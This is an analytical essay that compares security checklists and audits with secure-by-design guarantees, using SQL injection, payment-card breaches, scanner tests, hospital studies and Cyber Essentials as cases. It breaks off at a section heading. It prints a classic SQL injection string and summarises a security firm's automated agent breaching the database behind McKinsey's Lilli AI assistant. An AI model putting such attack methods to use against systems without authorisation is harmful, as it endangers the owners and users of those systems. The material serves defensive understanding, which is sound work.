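# Compliance checklists and secure-by-design in AI safety commitments

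## What a compliance checklist promises and what secure design promises

Companies that build software or artificial intelligence (AI) promise that their systems are safe, but the people who rely on those promises can seldom inspect the systems. Information security has two established ways to back such a promise. A company can work through a compliance checklist, a fixed list of measures or documents whose presence counts as meeting a standard. It can also build the product so that a given failure cannot happen, whatever users or attackers do. AI companies now use both, and the worth of their promises depends a good deal on which method backs them.

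### One flaw, two treatments

SQL injection is an old and common software flaw that people address with both checklists and secure design. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database, and many programs build those commands partly from text that a user has typed. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that advises programmers, gives a typical case in its *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*. A program takes a customer's name from a web form and adds it to the end of a command that looks up account balances by name. An attacker enters `tom' or '1'='1` instead of a name. The quotation mark after `tom` ends the name early, and the rest of the entry becomes part of the command. Because one always equals one, the condition is true for every customer, and the database returns all the balances.

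A shop that takes card payments can check its systems for security flaws with a scan. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets the card industry's security rules, describes the procedure in *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024). At least once every three months, an approved vendor probes the shop's internet-facing systems from outside. If the vendor's report contains no flaw ranked medium or high, the shop passes and can ask for an Attestation of Scan Compliance. The guide likens a scan to turning a doorknob to see whether the door is locked. A penetration test, in which a person tries to break in, is like picking the lock.

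The other treatment changes how the program sends queries to the database. In a parameterised query, the programmer writes the whole command beforehand, with a placeholder for the name, and the program sends the name separately. The database treats the name only as a value to look up. If the attacker enters `tom' or '1'='1`, the database searches for a customer with exactly that name and finds none. According to OWASP, the database will keep commands and data apart "regardless of what user input is supplied".

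The technique is well established. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, and the FBI note in *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) that the database MySQL has offered it since 2004. They wrote after attackers had used SQL injection against a file-transfer product and hit thousands of organisations. They also warn against relying instead on removing suspicious characters from user input, which they consider brittle and often easy to bypass.

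### The vocabulary of audits and designs

A control is a single security or safety measure, such as the quarterly scan or a rule that two people must approve access to a server. An audit checks whether a company meets stated requirements, usually by looking at a sample at one point in time. Outsiders may learn the result through an attestation, a statement, signed by an auditor or the company itself, that the company meets the requirements. An outside body issues a certification after an audit against a standard.

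Secure by design means that a product's security comes from its structure and default settings rather than from later fixes or the customer's care. Under the definition that CISA and the FBI use, manufacturers build products that "reasonably" protect against attackers exploiting defects, so a product can qualify without anyone having shown that a particular attack must fail. A design guarantee is stricter. It is a property that a system's structure enforces for every input, as long as stated assumptions hold.

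Scope and threat model also limit any such claim. Scope is the set of systems, risks and dates that an audit or test covers. A passing card scan has a narrow scope. The PCI Security Standards Council's *I have had an external vulnerability scan completed by an ASV* states that the scan report does not indicate that anyone has reviewed the standard's other requirements. A threat model specifies which attackers a defence should stop and what means they have. Parameterised queries defend against someone who can type anything into the form. They do not stop an employee who has the database password. If the program fails to check whose account it is, they also do not stop a customer who swaps one valid account number for another in a request.

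### Process evidence, test evidence and design guarantees

A safety promise can rest on paperwork, attempts to break the system, or how the system works, and most combine more than one of these.

Process evidence is proof that a procedure, policy or document exists and that staff followed it. For example, under requirement 6.2.4 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), companies that write their own software must have engineering techniques "defined and in use" to prevent or mitigate common attacks, including SQL injection. The assessor checks this by examining documented procedures and interviewing developers, so a company with a good manual and well-briefed staff could pass even if its code contained a query vulnerable to SQL injection. Under a neighbouring requirement, assessors do examine records of actual code changes, but they look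 for evidence that somebody reviewed each change. Process evidence is still necessary for parts of security that cannot be built into software, such as staff training and a plan for handling a break-in, and the absence of such a plan is an important audit finding.

Test evidence is the result of trying to make a system fail. One successful attempt proves that a flaw exists, but a run of failed attempts is much harder to interpret, since the system may be strong or the testers may have lacked the tools, skill or time to break it. For example, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study of seven US security regimes for the research organisation RAND, cites independent evaluations in which some card-industry scanners missed known flaws. Unlike paperwork, tests examine the real system, and they can turn up failures that nobody had thought to write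 a rule about.

Unlike the other two, a design guarantee covers inputs that no tester has tried. But it applies to only one property, and it doesn't hold if any of its assumptions is false.

In early 2026, an automated attack agent run by the security firm CodeWall broke into the database behind Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI assistant. Lilli's programmers had parameterised the values that users sent, but not the field names that labelled those values, which the program inserted directly into its SQL. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent noticed the field names in error messages, refined its probes over fifteen rounds, and could read and write the whole production database within two hours of starting. The agent got in through one of 22 connection points that required no login.

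CodeWall sells this kind of testing, and the figures for how much data was exposed are its own. But McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability itself in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), reported a fix within hours, and said its investigation had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had reached client data.

The gap was also documented. OWASP warns that table names, column names and sort order cannot be passed as parameters, so programmers should take them from the code itself or check them against a fixed list of permitted names. The guarantee held for every value that passed through a placeholder, but it rested on the unstated assumption that all user-supplied text did so. According to CodeWall, McKinsey's own scanners had found nothing in over two years, and a well-known open-source scanner missed the flaw too. Somebody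 had to check whether each query in the program followed the safe pattern, which is very close to an audit.

### How the two approaches combine

A checklist can require a particular kind of design. Requirement 6.2.4 does so loosely, and the card standard's rules on scope do so more strictly. Under those rules, a company may leave a computer out of the assessment only if it has isolated that computer so well that an attacker who took it over could not affect the security of card data. The assessor has to verify this isolation, which is a structural property of the system. On a smaller scale, CISA and the FBI urge software customers to ask their suppliers whether they have formally reviewed their code for SQL injection, a question that would fit on any purchasing questionnaire.

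An auditor can also examine the design itself. OWASP tells auditors of one common database product to search its stored procedures, small programs kept inside the database, for the commands that run assembled text as SQL. CISA and the FBI recommend that software makers supply programming libraries that make the safe query the default, and check for it whenever a developer submits a change. An auditor can confirm that this check runs and that nobody has switched it off. This is still an audit of a control, but it gives far more direct evidence about the code than an interview does.

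Practitioners disagree about how much compliance helps. In 2018 C4ISRNET, a defence-technology news outlet, reported on the dispute over guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Ron Ross, a NIST fellow, said that "compliance does work" when an organisation treats it as a way of managing risk across all its systems. Tom Etheridge of the security company CrowdStrike described clients who had just passed a NIST audit "with flying colors" and then hired his team to attack them. The team got in within a day. Both men had a stake in the question, because NIST writes the guidelines and CrowdStrike sells test attacks like the one Etheridge described. Their claims are compatible. The break-in shows that passing an audit does not guarantee that attackers will stay out, but the clients may well have been safer after the audit than before it.

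*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) treats the two approaches as complements for AI as well. NIST's main catalogue lists about 1,000 controls in 20 families, and the paper found no equivalent for AI at the time. Such catalogues cover organisation-wide matters, like governance and insider threats, that a focus on the stages of building a product can miss. But a company with a thousand controls may struggle to tell which matter most, or which real attacks they would stop.

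### Prescriptive, outcome-based and risk-informed requirements

Rule-makers can word a requirement in different ways, and the wording affects what an auditor can do with it. Mitch and colleagues distinguish three.

A prescriptive requirement specifies how to protect something. For example, US rules for contractors who handle classified information set detailed procedures that every contractor must follow. An outcome-based requirement specifies the result and lets the organisation choose how to achieve it. A US programme for high-risk chemical plants set 18 such standards, including deterring theft and controlling access, until its legal authority expired in 2023. Under these standards, a university laboratory on an open campus could lock and guard one building, whereas a prescriptive rule might have required a fence around the grounds. A risk-informed requirement varies with the danger each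 organisation faces. The organisation usually has to assess that danger first, as medical providers must under US health-privacy law.

A prescriptive rule against SQL injection would be "use parameterised queries". The PCI Security Standards Council already has an outcome-based version. Beside requirement 6.2.4, it prints an objective for companies that prefer to choose their own methods, which is that their software "cannot be exploited via common attacks and related vulnerabilities". This is only a goal, although it sounds like a design guarantee. A company might offer a proof about its code or a folder of test reports as evidence that it meets the goal, and an assessor would have to decide whether that was enough.

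### Why buyers, insurers and regulators ask for lists

That need for judgement explains much of the appeal of fixed lists. A buyer choosing between ten suppliers, or an insurer pricing thousands of policies, cannot read everyone's code but can compare answers to the same questions. Regulators have the same difficulty. US health-privacy law covers more than a million organisations, Mitch and colleagues report, and the responsible department cannot routinely visit them. Clear rules also make penalties easier to defend, because the dispute is over whether a measure was present, not whether security was good enough. Companies can gain too. A security manager told the RAND team that unambiguous rules were easier to follow, and a firm may spend on protection more willingly if it trusts that its competitors bear the same costs.

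Flexible rules also have drawbacks. Somebody competent must review each security plan, two reviewers may disagree, and small organisations often lack the staff to write a plan. Flexible regimes can also fall out of date. The chemical programme did not revise its cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years. The usual complaint against prescriptive lists, which RAND's interviewees also made, is that organisations complete the steps and assume that they are therefore secure.

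### Four questions to put to a safety promise

The same four questions apply to a shop's card-security certificate and to an AI company's safety framework (its published policy on dangerous capabilities): what the company promises, who checks and who pays the checker, what the checker examines, and what happened when somebody attacked.

The second question matters more than it may seem. The US Department of Defense at first let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity. Mitch and colleagues recount that when auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found contractors that lacked multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and protected sensitive government information poorly. The department has since required many contractors to undergo outside assessment. An outside assessor whom the company picks and pays is an improvement on self-attestation, but still has an incentive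 to keep the company as a customer.

The promise of the quarterly card scan is that it found no serious flaw. The merchant selects a vendor from an approved list to run the scan, and the vendor examines what it can reach from the internet. Whether the scan improves security has to be judged from the record of breaches, which is often thin. Mitch and colleagues could not determine which kind of regime gives the best security, because so little public data exists on how the regulated companies fared.

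## The payment card standard and the breaches of certified companies

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to every organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data. Several companies passed the industry's assessment and then lost millions of card numbers. Public accounts from prosecutors, Senate staff and hired investigators describe how the attackers got in.

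### Who checks and who pays

PCI DSS has twelve main requirements, covering firewalls, secure settings, stored data, encryption, antivirus software, software development, access rights, logins, physical access, logging, testing and written policies. The PCI Security Standards Council writes the standard and approves the people who check compliance, but it plays no part in enforcement, according to its *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* (2018).

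*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) explains that the standard is enforced through contracts. To keep its account, a shop must report its compliance to its acquirer, the bank that handles its card payments. Banks in turn report to the card brands, such as Visa and Mastercard.

Merchants that process more card transactions are checked more closely. Every merchant fills in a self-assessment questionnaire and has a vendor scan its systems from outside. A merchant with more than six million card transactions a year must also have a visit from a Qualified Security Assessor, who inspects network and database settings, examines software updates and interviews staff. This visit is sometimes optional for merchants with between one and six million transactions. Most merchants have fewer than one million, and no assessor visits them.

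The questionnaire depends heavily on the merchant's honesty. Rahaman and colleagues reviewed the 340 questions in the most comprehensive version for merchants and found that 271 concerned company policies or features of applications that no outsider could verify automatically. A scanner could verify only 31 of the other 69. They also found no direct legal penalty for a false answer, although a card brand may fine a merchant whose failure to comply leads to a breach.

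Companies pay for their own compliance assessments. The scanning services that Rahaman and colleagues tried cost between about $240 and $3,000 a year, and approved vendors pay the council a fee to be listed. Larger companies hire their own assessors. The banks and card brands that rely on the results don't pay for them, but they can recover money after a breach. According to Heartland Payment Systems' *Form 10-K*, the payment company's annual report for 2008, Visa can fine the banks that sponsor a payment company, and those banks can then seek the money from the company.

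### Heartland

When Heartland described the fines, it had just discovered one of the largest thefts of card data on record. The company processed card payments for about 169,000 small and medium-sized merchants. In *Heartland Payment Systems*, Cheney (2010) reports on a workshop at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia where the company's chief executive, Robert Carr, explained the breach. Since about 2001, the code behind one web form had contained an SQL injection flaw that gave access to the corporate network. Annual internal and external audits had missed it.

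*United States of America v. Albert Gonzalez*, the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment of Gonzalez and two unnamed hackers in or near Russia, describes the attack. Gonzalez and an accomplice picked targets from a list of Fortune 500 companies and visited shops to see which payment systems they used. On or about 26 December 2007, the two hackers entered Heartland's corporate network through SQL injection. The group wrote its malware to evade antivirus software and tested it against about 20 such programs.

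Heartland ran its card processing on a separate network, and the intruders spent months trying to reach it. In April 2008, about four months after the break-in, an outside assessor confirmed that Heartland complied with PCI DSS. Heartland had received the same confirmation every year since the standard began.

The intruders then installed a sniffer, a program that records data as it crosses a network. According to a Mastercard alert quoted in *More Heartland details leak out* (2009), the theft lasted from 14 May to 19 August 2008. It probably ended by accident when Heartland, still unaware of the sniffer, made routine system upgrades as part of its PCI DSS work. The standard may therefore have helped end a theft that its assessors had failed to prevent. Visa noticed suspicious activity on some accounts in late October, and Heartland found the malware on 13 January 2009. According to the indictment,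 the intruders stole about 130 million card numbers.

The sniffer could read the numbers because they travelled through Heartland's systems unencrypted. According to Heartland, industry rules did not require encryption there. The company's assessors therefore had no reason to report this weakness, though they might have caught the other flaw.

Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies after the breach and restored it in May 2009, after the company passed its compliance assessment again. Visa's *Heartland Payment Systems Agrees on Settlement* (2010) records that Heartland agreed to pay up to $60 million to compensate banks that issued Visa cards.

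### Target

The American retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, as its finance chief, John Mulligan, told the Senate the following February. The trade magazine Digital Transactions wrote that Target was joining a growing list of companies that had reported a breach less than a year after passing.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press reports, testimony and outside analyses. The attack began at Fazio Mechanical, a small Pennsylvania refrigeration contractor that had remote access to Target's network for billing and project management. Attackers sent Fazio emails carrying malware, stole its login details and were inside Target's network by 12 November.

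Between 15 and 28 November, the attackers put malware on a small number of cash registers, and by 30 November they had infected most of them. The malware copied card data from a register's memory while it was briefly unencrypted. On 30 November the attackers also began installing software to carry the stolen data out. Target's intrusion detection system raised an urgent alert at each installation, but the security team did not act. Target learned of the breach from the Department of Justice on 12 December. The breach affected about 40 million accounts for cards used in Target's US stores from 27 November to 18 December. Target later disclosed that the attackers had also taken personal details of up to 70 million customers. By the time the Congressional Research Service published *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*, Target had reported costs of $248 million.

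PCI DSS required a second proof of identity for remote access to payment networks. But the billing system that Fazio probably used was not technically part of the payment network, and Target rarely asked minor contractors for a second proof. The lack of a second proof would have mattered much less if Target had isolated its registers from the rest of its systems.

Days after its breach became public, Target hired testers from Verizon, a telecoms and security company. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, obtained their confidential report. The testers found "no controls limiting their access to any system", including the registers. In one case they reached checkout registers after taking over a deli meat scale in a different store. Target had a password policy, but staff were not following it, and the testers cracked 86% of about 547,000 passwords within a week. Target also had a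 comprehensive programme for scanning its own systems, but it was slow to fix the flaws it found or did not fix them at all.

An assessor who asked for a password policy or a scanning programme would have found both. Verizon's testers attacked from the internet in February 2014 and couldn't get into any of the systems they tried. Target had made improvements by then, so this result doesn't show how it would have fared the previous September. An outside scan also tests only external defences, and Target's attackers came in with a contractor's password.

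### Was any breached company compliant?

The industry's usual reply is that no breached company was compliant at the time of its breach. The main evidence comes from Verizon, which both sells PCI DSS assessments and investigates breaches. Its *2015 PCI Compliance Report* states that in ten years of investigations, Verizon's forensic team had never found a breached company to be compliant at the time. Verizon repeated the finding in 2017 and added a comparison, reported by Information Security Buzz, in which the breached companies showed lower compliance on ten of the twelve requirements.

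The reply is circular whenever the breach itself serves as proof of non-compliance. If an attacker succeeds with SQL injection, which the standard tells companies to guard against, an investigator can always conclude that the company failed to meet that requirement, so no such breach could count against the standard. A single missing control is also enough to make a company non-compliant, and after a breach the investigator already knows where to look.

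Non-compliance was also common among companies that had not been in the news. Verizon examines many of its customers at an interim assessment some months before the yearly one, and in 2014 only 20% were fully compliant at that point. If compliance had no effect on the risk of a breach, about a fifth of breached companies should also have been compliant. The chance of finding no compliant companies among ten breached ones would then be 0.8 to the tenth power, or 11%, and among twenty it would be about 1%.

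A long run of non-compliant victims would be some evidence that compliance protects companies, provided that Verizon judged both groups in the same way. It probably didn't, since a forensic team explaining a known break-in will search harder than an assessor working from a sample. Compliance was also less common in earlier years. At the 2012 rate of 7.5%, twenty breaches would include no compliant victim about a fifth of the time by chance. The comparison across the twelve requirements is better evidence than the absence of compliant victims, but it also suffers from unequal scrutiny, and companies that neglect the standard may neglect other parts of security too.

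Verizon's data are stronger evidence that compliance lapses between audits. Its 2015 report found that only 28.6% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. The share that passed the interim check rose to 55.4% in 2016 and fell to 27.9% in 2019, according to Security Management's *Payment Problems*. The companies are Verizon's own customers rather than a random sample, and the figures are not always consistent. For 2015, Verizon (2016) gives 37.1%, while coverage of the following year's report gives 48.4%.

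Most of these lapses involve a small part of the standard. In Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024), the share of controls missing at interim checks in 2023 ranged from 2.3% for physical access to 9.1% for security testing. A company can fail because of a late scan or an out-of-date document. But companies failed to keep up regular security testing more often than any other requirement, and only 47.6% met it in full. The report blames a "fire and forget" approach, in which companies install controls without checking whether they still work.

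A lapse in compliance after certification doesn't explain the Heartland breach very well. *Heartland Reestablishes PCI Compliance* (2009), by the law firm Fox Rothschild, gave the usual account that Heartland passed in April 2008 and fell out of compliance some time later. In a statement reproduced in *Three processors breached all claim to have been compliant* (2009), Heartland said that it had changed nothing significant between the April certificate and the May intrusion into its payment system. Heartland had an interest in saying so, but the flawed web form was years old, and the intruders were already on the corporate network when the assessor signed. If the flaw broke the rules in May, it also broke them in April, and the assessor had either missed it or left that network out of scope. Carr himself concluded that auditors need a wide enough scope to notice a route from one network into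 another.

The evidence on Target is less direct because Verizon tested the company three months after it was certified, and some controls may have weakened in that time. But a company of that size is unlikely to have lost its internal barriers and acquired hundreds of thousands of weak passwords in three months.

The industry's reply is therefore a better defense of the standard than of the certificate. A bank or customer can see only the certificate and cannot tell whether the company would pass again today. Researchers have also found flaws that remain even when a company complies perfectly.

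### A shop with 35 planted flaws

Rahaman and colleagues tested the scanners on a working online shop that they built from popular open-source software, with a dummy payment system and 35 planted flaws related to PCI DSS. A scanner could in principle detect 29 of these from outside. The other six concerned stored data, such as card numbers saved in plain text, and the researchers included them to show what an outside scan cannot detect.

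They then ordered scans like any other customer. Each service first scanned the shop with every flaw in place. The researchers repaired only what the service told them to, ordered another scan, and repeated this until the shop passed, then counted the remaining flaws.

The researchers completed this with six services, two of them on free trials with the same features as the paid version. Four of the six were on the council's approved list. The other two sold PCI scans without approval, and the researchers included them because some real shops use such services.

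| Service | Price | Approved | Flaws detected, of 29 | Flaws left in the certified shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |
| 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |

Services 1 and 4 have identical results because the cheaper one ran on the other's scanning system, so a merchant could pay six times as much for the same scan.

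All six services certified a shop with serious flaws. None noticed that it sent login details over an unencrypted connection, and none found either of the two SQL injection flaws, which were in the customer and administrator login pages. The services had tried to find flaws, sending between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests each, according to the shop's traffic logs. One reported a SQL injection flaw in harmless code that let customers switch currency, and the researchers had to change that code to pass. The researchers also ran four general-purpose website scanners, and only one of those found one of the real SQL injection flaws.

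The services missed these flaws partly because such flaws are hard to find from outside. Passing the shop after finding a flaw is harder to excuse. All six services detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which is an automatic failure under the council's guidelines, but only services 2 and 5 demanded a repair. According to the paper's abstract, none of the six fully complied with the guidelines. The results section gives the number of violators as five because it counts only the services that certified the shop despite flaws they had detected. Service 2 required a repair for every flaw it reported, but it also certified the shop with flaws it had missed.

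The researchers then wrote a scanner that could run 17 of the tests without disturbing a live site, and used it on 1,203 websites that took card payments. It found at least one violation on 94% of them. On 86%, or 1,031 sites, it found a violation that should have disqualified the shop, and 43% had two or more.

By far the most common disqualifying fault behind the 86% figure, found on 63% of sites, was loading program code from elsewhere without checking that nobody had altered it, which an attacker would need some effort to exploit. More immediate dangers were rarer. 14% of the sites did not force visitors onto an encrypted connection, 9% ran vulnerable remote-access software, 5% left their database port open to the internet, and none had a default database password. The researchers also assumed that these shops had passed a scan, since banks demand one, but did not confirm it for each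 site. Some banks may not have been reading the reports. The scanner seems to have been accurate, with only one false alarm when the researchers checked its results for 100 of the sites by hand.

The researchers had no means of testing on-site assessments, the kind that Heartland and Target passed, so their study provides little evidence about them. The incentive to be lenient with a paying customer may affect both on-site assessments and scans, and critics have since made similar accusations against auditors of AI suppliers. Rahaman and colleagues still thought the problem could be fixed, because one council approves all the scanning vendors. When they sent it their findings, the council replied that it routinely warns or removes vendors after complaints from customers. It also passed the paper to the companies that run its approval tests.

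### Making stolen card data useless

The card industry has also changed its cards and payment systems so that a thief gains less from breaking in. Carr told the Philadelphia workshop that Heartland had considered chip cards, tokenisation and end-to-end encryption.

A magnetic stripe carries the same data every time, so anyone who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip generates data that changes with each transaction, so a thief who records one payment can't use it to make a working chip card. This protection holds even if the shop's network is poorly guarded, provided the chip and the terminal work as intended. Rahaman and colleagues cite earlier research that found ways to bypass chip card security through tampered terminals and flaws in the protocol.

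Chips don't hide the card number, which still passes through the shop's systems in readable form. Tokenisation replaces the number with a stand-in, or token, so that the shop doesn't need to keep the real one. Point-to-point encryption scrambles the number in the card reader, and the shop doesn't have the key. With this encryption, malware like that on Target's registers would have collected scrambled data, unless someone had tampered with the readers or stolen the key.

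Heartland chose encryption and began selling its own encrypting terminals. These could also reduce the scope of a merchant's audit, because systems that never hold readable card data can fall outside the assessment. Heartland told investors that an outside assessor, Coalfire, had found that the terminals could reduce the scope of merchants' assessments by up to 79%. That figure is a best case reported by the seller, but a merchant might pay for a better design for this reason even if it only wanted a cheaper audit.

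The card brands also used financial pressure to promote chips. From October 2015, most major brands in the United States shifted the cost of counterfeit fraud in shops towards whichever side had not adopted the new technology. The deadline for petrol pumps was two years later. A shop that kept its old terminals could still take cards, but it risked paying for counterfeit fraud. This incentive did not depend on anyone inspecting the shop.

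The guarantee is narrow, however, because the chip plays no part when someone types in a card number to shop online. Verizon's 2015 report gave the example of Canada, which introduced chip cards in 2008. Losses from counterfeit, lost and stolen cards fell there, but by 2013 fraud without the physical card had grown by more than those losses had fallen. The growth of online shopping may explain part of that increase.

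Tokens have a similar gap, because a customer has to enter the real number at least once, and thieves now target that moment. Verizon's 2024 report describes attackers who tamper with scripts, small programs that a payment page loads from other companies, to copy card details as the customer types them. The theft happens before the shop can encrypt the number or replace it with a token. It also exploits the missing check that Rahaman and colleagues found on 63% of shops in 2019.

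### Version 4 of the standard

The council has responded to this attack with new rules. Version 4.0 of PCI DSS replaced version 3.2.1 at the end of March 2024, and Verizon (2023) counted 64 new requirements in what it called the largest change since 2004. Merchants must now keep an inventory of the scripts on their payment pages and authorise each one. The new version also puts more weight on whether a control achieves its purpose, which the old one did not explicitly require companies to test. In its 2024 report, Verizon considered it too early to tell whether the changes would make compliance last longer.

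The old payment card standard required companies to list every computer and program within its scope, and assessors rely on this list to decide what to examine. In Verizon's interim checks for 2023, only 72.3% of companies fully met this rule, down from 82.9% the year before.

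## Hospitals and small firms: whether audited security rules reduce breaches

Heartland and Target show that a company can pass an assessment and still lose its customers' data. To find out whether passing lowers the risk, researchers need to compare organisations that follow audited rules with similar ones that don't. Individual breaches can't show this, because they leave out the companies that passed and had no breach and the companies that never sought a certificate. Researchers have attempted such a comparison with American hospitals, and the British government cites one based on insurance claims.

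### The selection problem

Security certificates are not assigned at random. A company that seeks one may already employ a careful IT manager and might have had few breaches anyway, which would make the certificate look more useful than it is. Other distortions make certificates look less useful than they are. Standards often require network monitoring, which reveals intrusions that unmonitored companies miss, so a certified company may report more breaches even if it suffers fewer. A company may also buy protection or seek a certificate because it has just been hacked.

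Researchers could solve most of this by certifying a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers and counting the break-ins in both halves. None of the studies below did so. They used statistical methods that correct for only some of the differences between the groups.

### Security tools in American hospitals

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, followed about 80% of US hospitals from 2005 to 2013, with 5,882 in the final year. They counted how many security technologies each hospital had in use, which is roughly what a checklist measures, from a list that included firewalls, antivirus software, encryption, intrusion detection and fingerprint scanners. They matched these counts to public announcements of data breaches.

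Angst and colleagues recorded 938 breaches, which is more than the number of separate incidents. When a hospital chain announced a breach, they counted it against every hospital in the chain, because most hospitals share a patient index with the rest of their group. An earlier study that used the same sources without this rule found 234 affected hospitals between 2005 and 2010, while Angst and colleagues found 515.

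Hospitals with more tools had more breaches, though the researchers had expected fewer. At the start of the period, each additional tool was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach (a log-odds coefficient of 0.34), and the association did not weaken over the following years.

The researchers explain this by distinguishing hospitals that adopt security "symbolically", for appearance, from those that adopt it "substantively" and build it into their daily work. No database records which hospitals do which, so the researchers used a statistical model to sort them into two groups by how their breach risk changed over time. In one group, the risk climbed steeply, and faster in hospitals with more tools. In the other, it levelled off after 2006. Hospitals in the first group tended to be smaller, older, for-profit or religious, and to belong to smaller chains. Teaching hospitals tended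 to fall into the second, although the researchers had predicted the reverse.

The idea is plausible, but this is weak evidence for it. The model formed the groups from the breach records, so one group was bound to have a worse record. The label "symbolic" is the researchers' interpretation, and nobody visited the hospitals to see whether staff used the tools. By 2013, the model put the yearly breach risk of the group with rising risk about 38 percentage points above the other group's, yet only 2% of all hospitals had a breach that year. If the model is right, the group with rising risk can have included no more than about one hospital in twenty.

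The security tools did not clearly help the substantive adopters either. Angst and colleagues write that security investments prevented breaches in that group, but their estimates show only that the risk stopped rising. Substantive adopters with more tools started with higher odds of a breach than those with fewer, and the gap did not narrow.

The study doesn't establish that firewalls and encryption cause breaches. The researchers tested whether hospitals were buying tools in response to breaches, by using each year's tools to predict later breaches and each year's breaches to predict later tools, and the results barely changed. They suggest that hospitals with impressive security may attract hackers or have more data worth stealing. Better detection could also explain the link, since intrusion detection was one of the tools they counted and an unnoticed breach never reaches a public list.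 The study does undermine the practice of judging a hospital's security by the number of tools it owns.

### Hospitals that signed an attestation

Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, studied attestation under "meaningful use", a US programme in which hospitals and doctors signed statements that they were using electronic health records properly and protecting the data in them. SOAPware's *Protect Electronic Health Information*, a manual for medical-office software, reproduces the security item for doctors, who had to answer yes to having carried out or reviewed a security risk analysis, installed updates as necessary and corrected the deficiencies they found.

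Kwon and Johnson paired hospitals that attested with hospitals that had not but, based on their recorded characteristics, seemed about as likely to. They then compared how breaches changed in each group, a method called difference-in-differences. If breaches fell from five to three per hundred hospitals among those that attested, and from five to four among the others, they would attribute the extra fall of one to attestation. This method accounts for lasting differences between the groups, such as a long-standing habit of care, but not for changes that happen at the same time as the attestation, such as the arrival of a new head of security.

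The effect of attestation depended on the kind of breach. Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and fell later. Attestation was not linked to malicious breaches by insiders.

This finding is more encouraging than the count of tools, and the study's design suits the question better. Staff accidents may have risen and then fallen because a new records system confused people at first, or because hospitals began to notice mistakes they had previously missed. But hospitals that attested were also changing how they kept their records, so the study can't separate the effect of the security item from that of the rest of the programme. The short-lived gain against outsiders also resembles the payment card industry's experience of controls that lapse after the assessor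 leaves.

The same two researchers had earlier found signs that the benefit depends on how mature a hospital's security already is. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), a study of 243 hospitals, estimated the effects of breaches on compliance and of compliance on breaches at the same time. Among hospitals with mature security operations, breaches hurt compliance, but compliance had no effect on security. Such hospitals may already do most of what the rules require.

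Another hospital study points towards a benefit from shared rules. Wattal and colleagues, in *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?*, studied health information exchanges, networks through which hospitals pass patient records to one another. Across more than 3,000 hospitals between 2010 and 2015, joining an exchange cut the likelihood of a breach by 35%, and by more in states with laws on the security of exchanges. Hospitals that joined also adopted more security software, so in this study more tools went along with fewer breaches, the reverse of what Angst and colleagues found. Membership brings technology and demanding partners as well as rules, and the 35% is the combined effect of all three.

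### Cyber Essentials and its five controls

The best case for checklists may be a very short one, Cyber Essentials, a British government certification scheme launched in 2014. It requires five kinds of control: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on user accounts, and protection against malware. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, chose them to counter a specific threat, which its *Cyber Essentials brochure* describes as attacks that come over the internet and use publicly known tools. Outside experts proposed many more controls, but the NCSC kept the original five after considering whether each addition would make a tangible difference against those attacks and what a longer list would cost companies.

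A Cyber Essentials certificate lasts a year and comes in two levels. For the basic level, a company assesses itself and an outside body verifies its answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent tester also examines a sample of the company's systems.

Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, cites a 2015 test by Such and colleagues. The scheme's five controls mitigated 99% of the vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit from the internet, and none were mitigated without them. This is good evidence that the controls suit the scheme's threat model. It is weaker evidence of the benefit of a certificate, because the test compared networks with all five controls to networks with none, and many uncertified companies have a firewall and install updates.

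Most of the evaluation covers companies' opinions of the scheme. The consultants surveyed 606 organisations that held a certificate or had let one lapse, and 516 that had never had one. Of the certificate users, 82% were confident that the controls protect against common threats, and 85% believed the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks. Having paid for a certificate gives them some reason to think well of it, and neither figure measures how many attacks occurred.

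The survey is more useful as evidence of selection. Certificate users thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place anyway. Pye Tait Consulting notes that these organisations may have been more inclined towards security from the start, but may also have been overconfident about what they would have done. Users also rated their worry about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 among organisations that had never held a certificate. They may have become more worried through the scheme, or joined it because they were already worried. Also, 64% said that certification made them better at identifying a common attack, which would tend to raise the number of incidents they report.

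Selection is probably strongest among the smallest firms, because so few of them take part. When the scheme turned ten in 2024, The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate, fewer than 1% of those eligible. Take-up has grown since. *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), published by CyberSmart, which sells help with certification, counts 46,245 certificates issued in the year to June 2026. That is equivalent to about 52% of large employers and 24% of medium-sized ones, but only 7.4% of small firms and 1.4% of the smallest. A certified ten-person company is therefore unusual, and it may differ from other companies its size in ways that affect its risk.

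### The insurance figure

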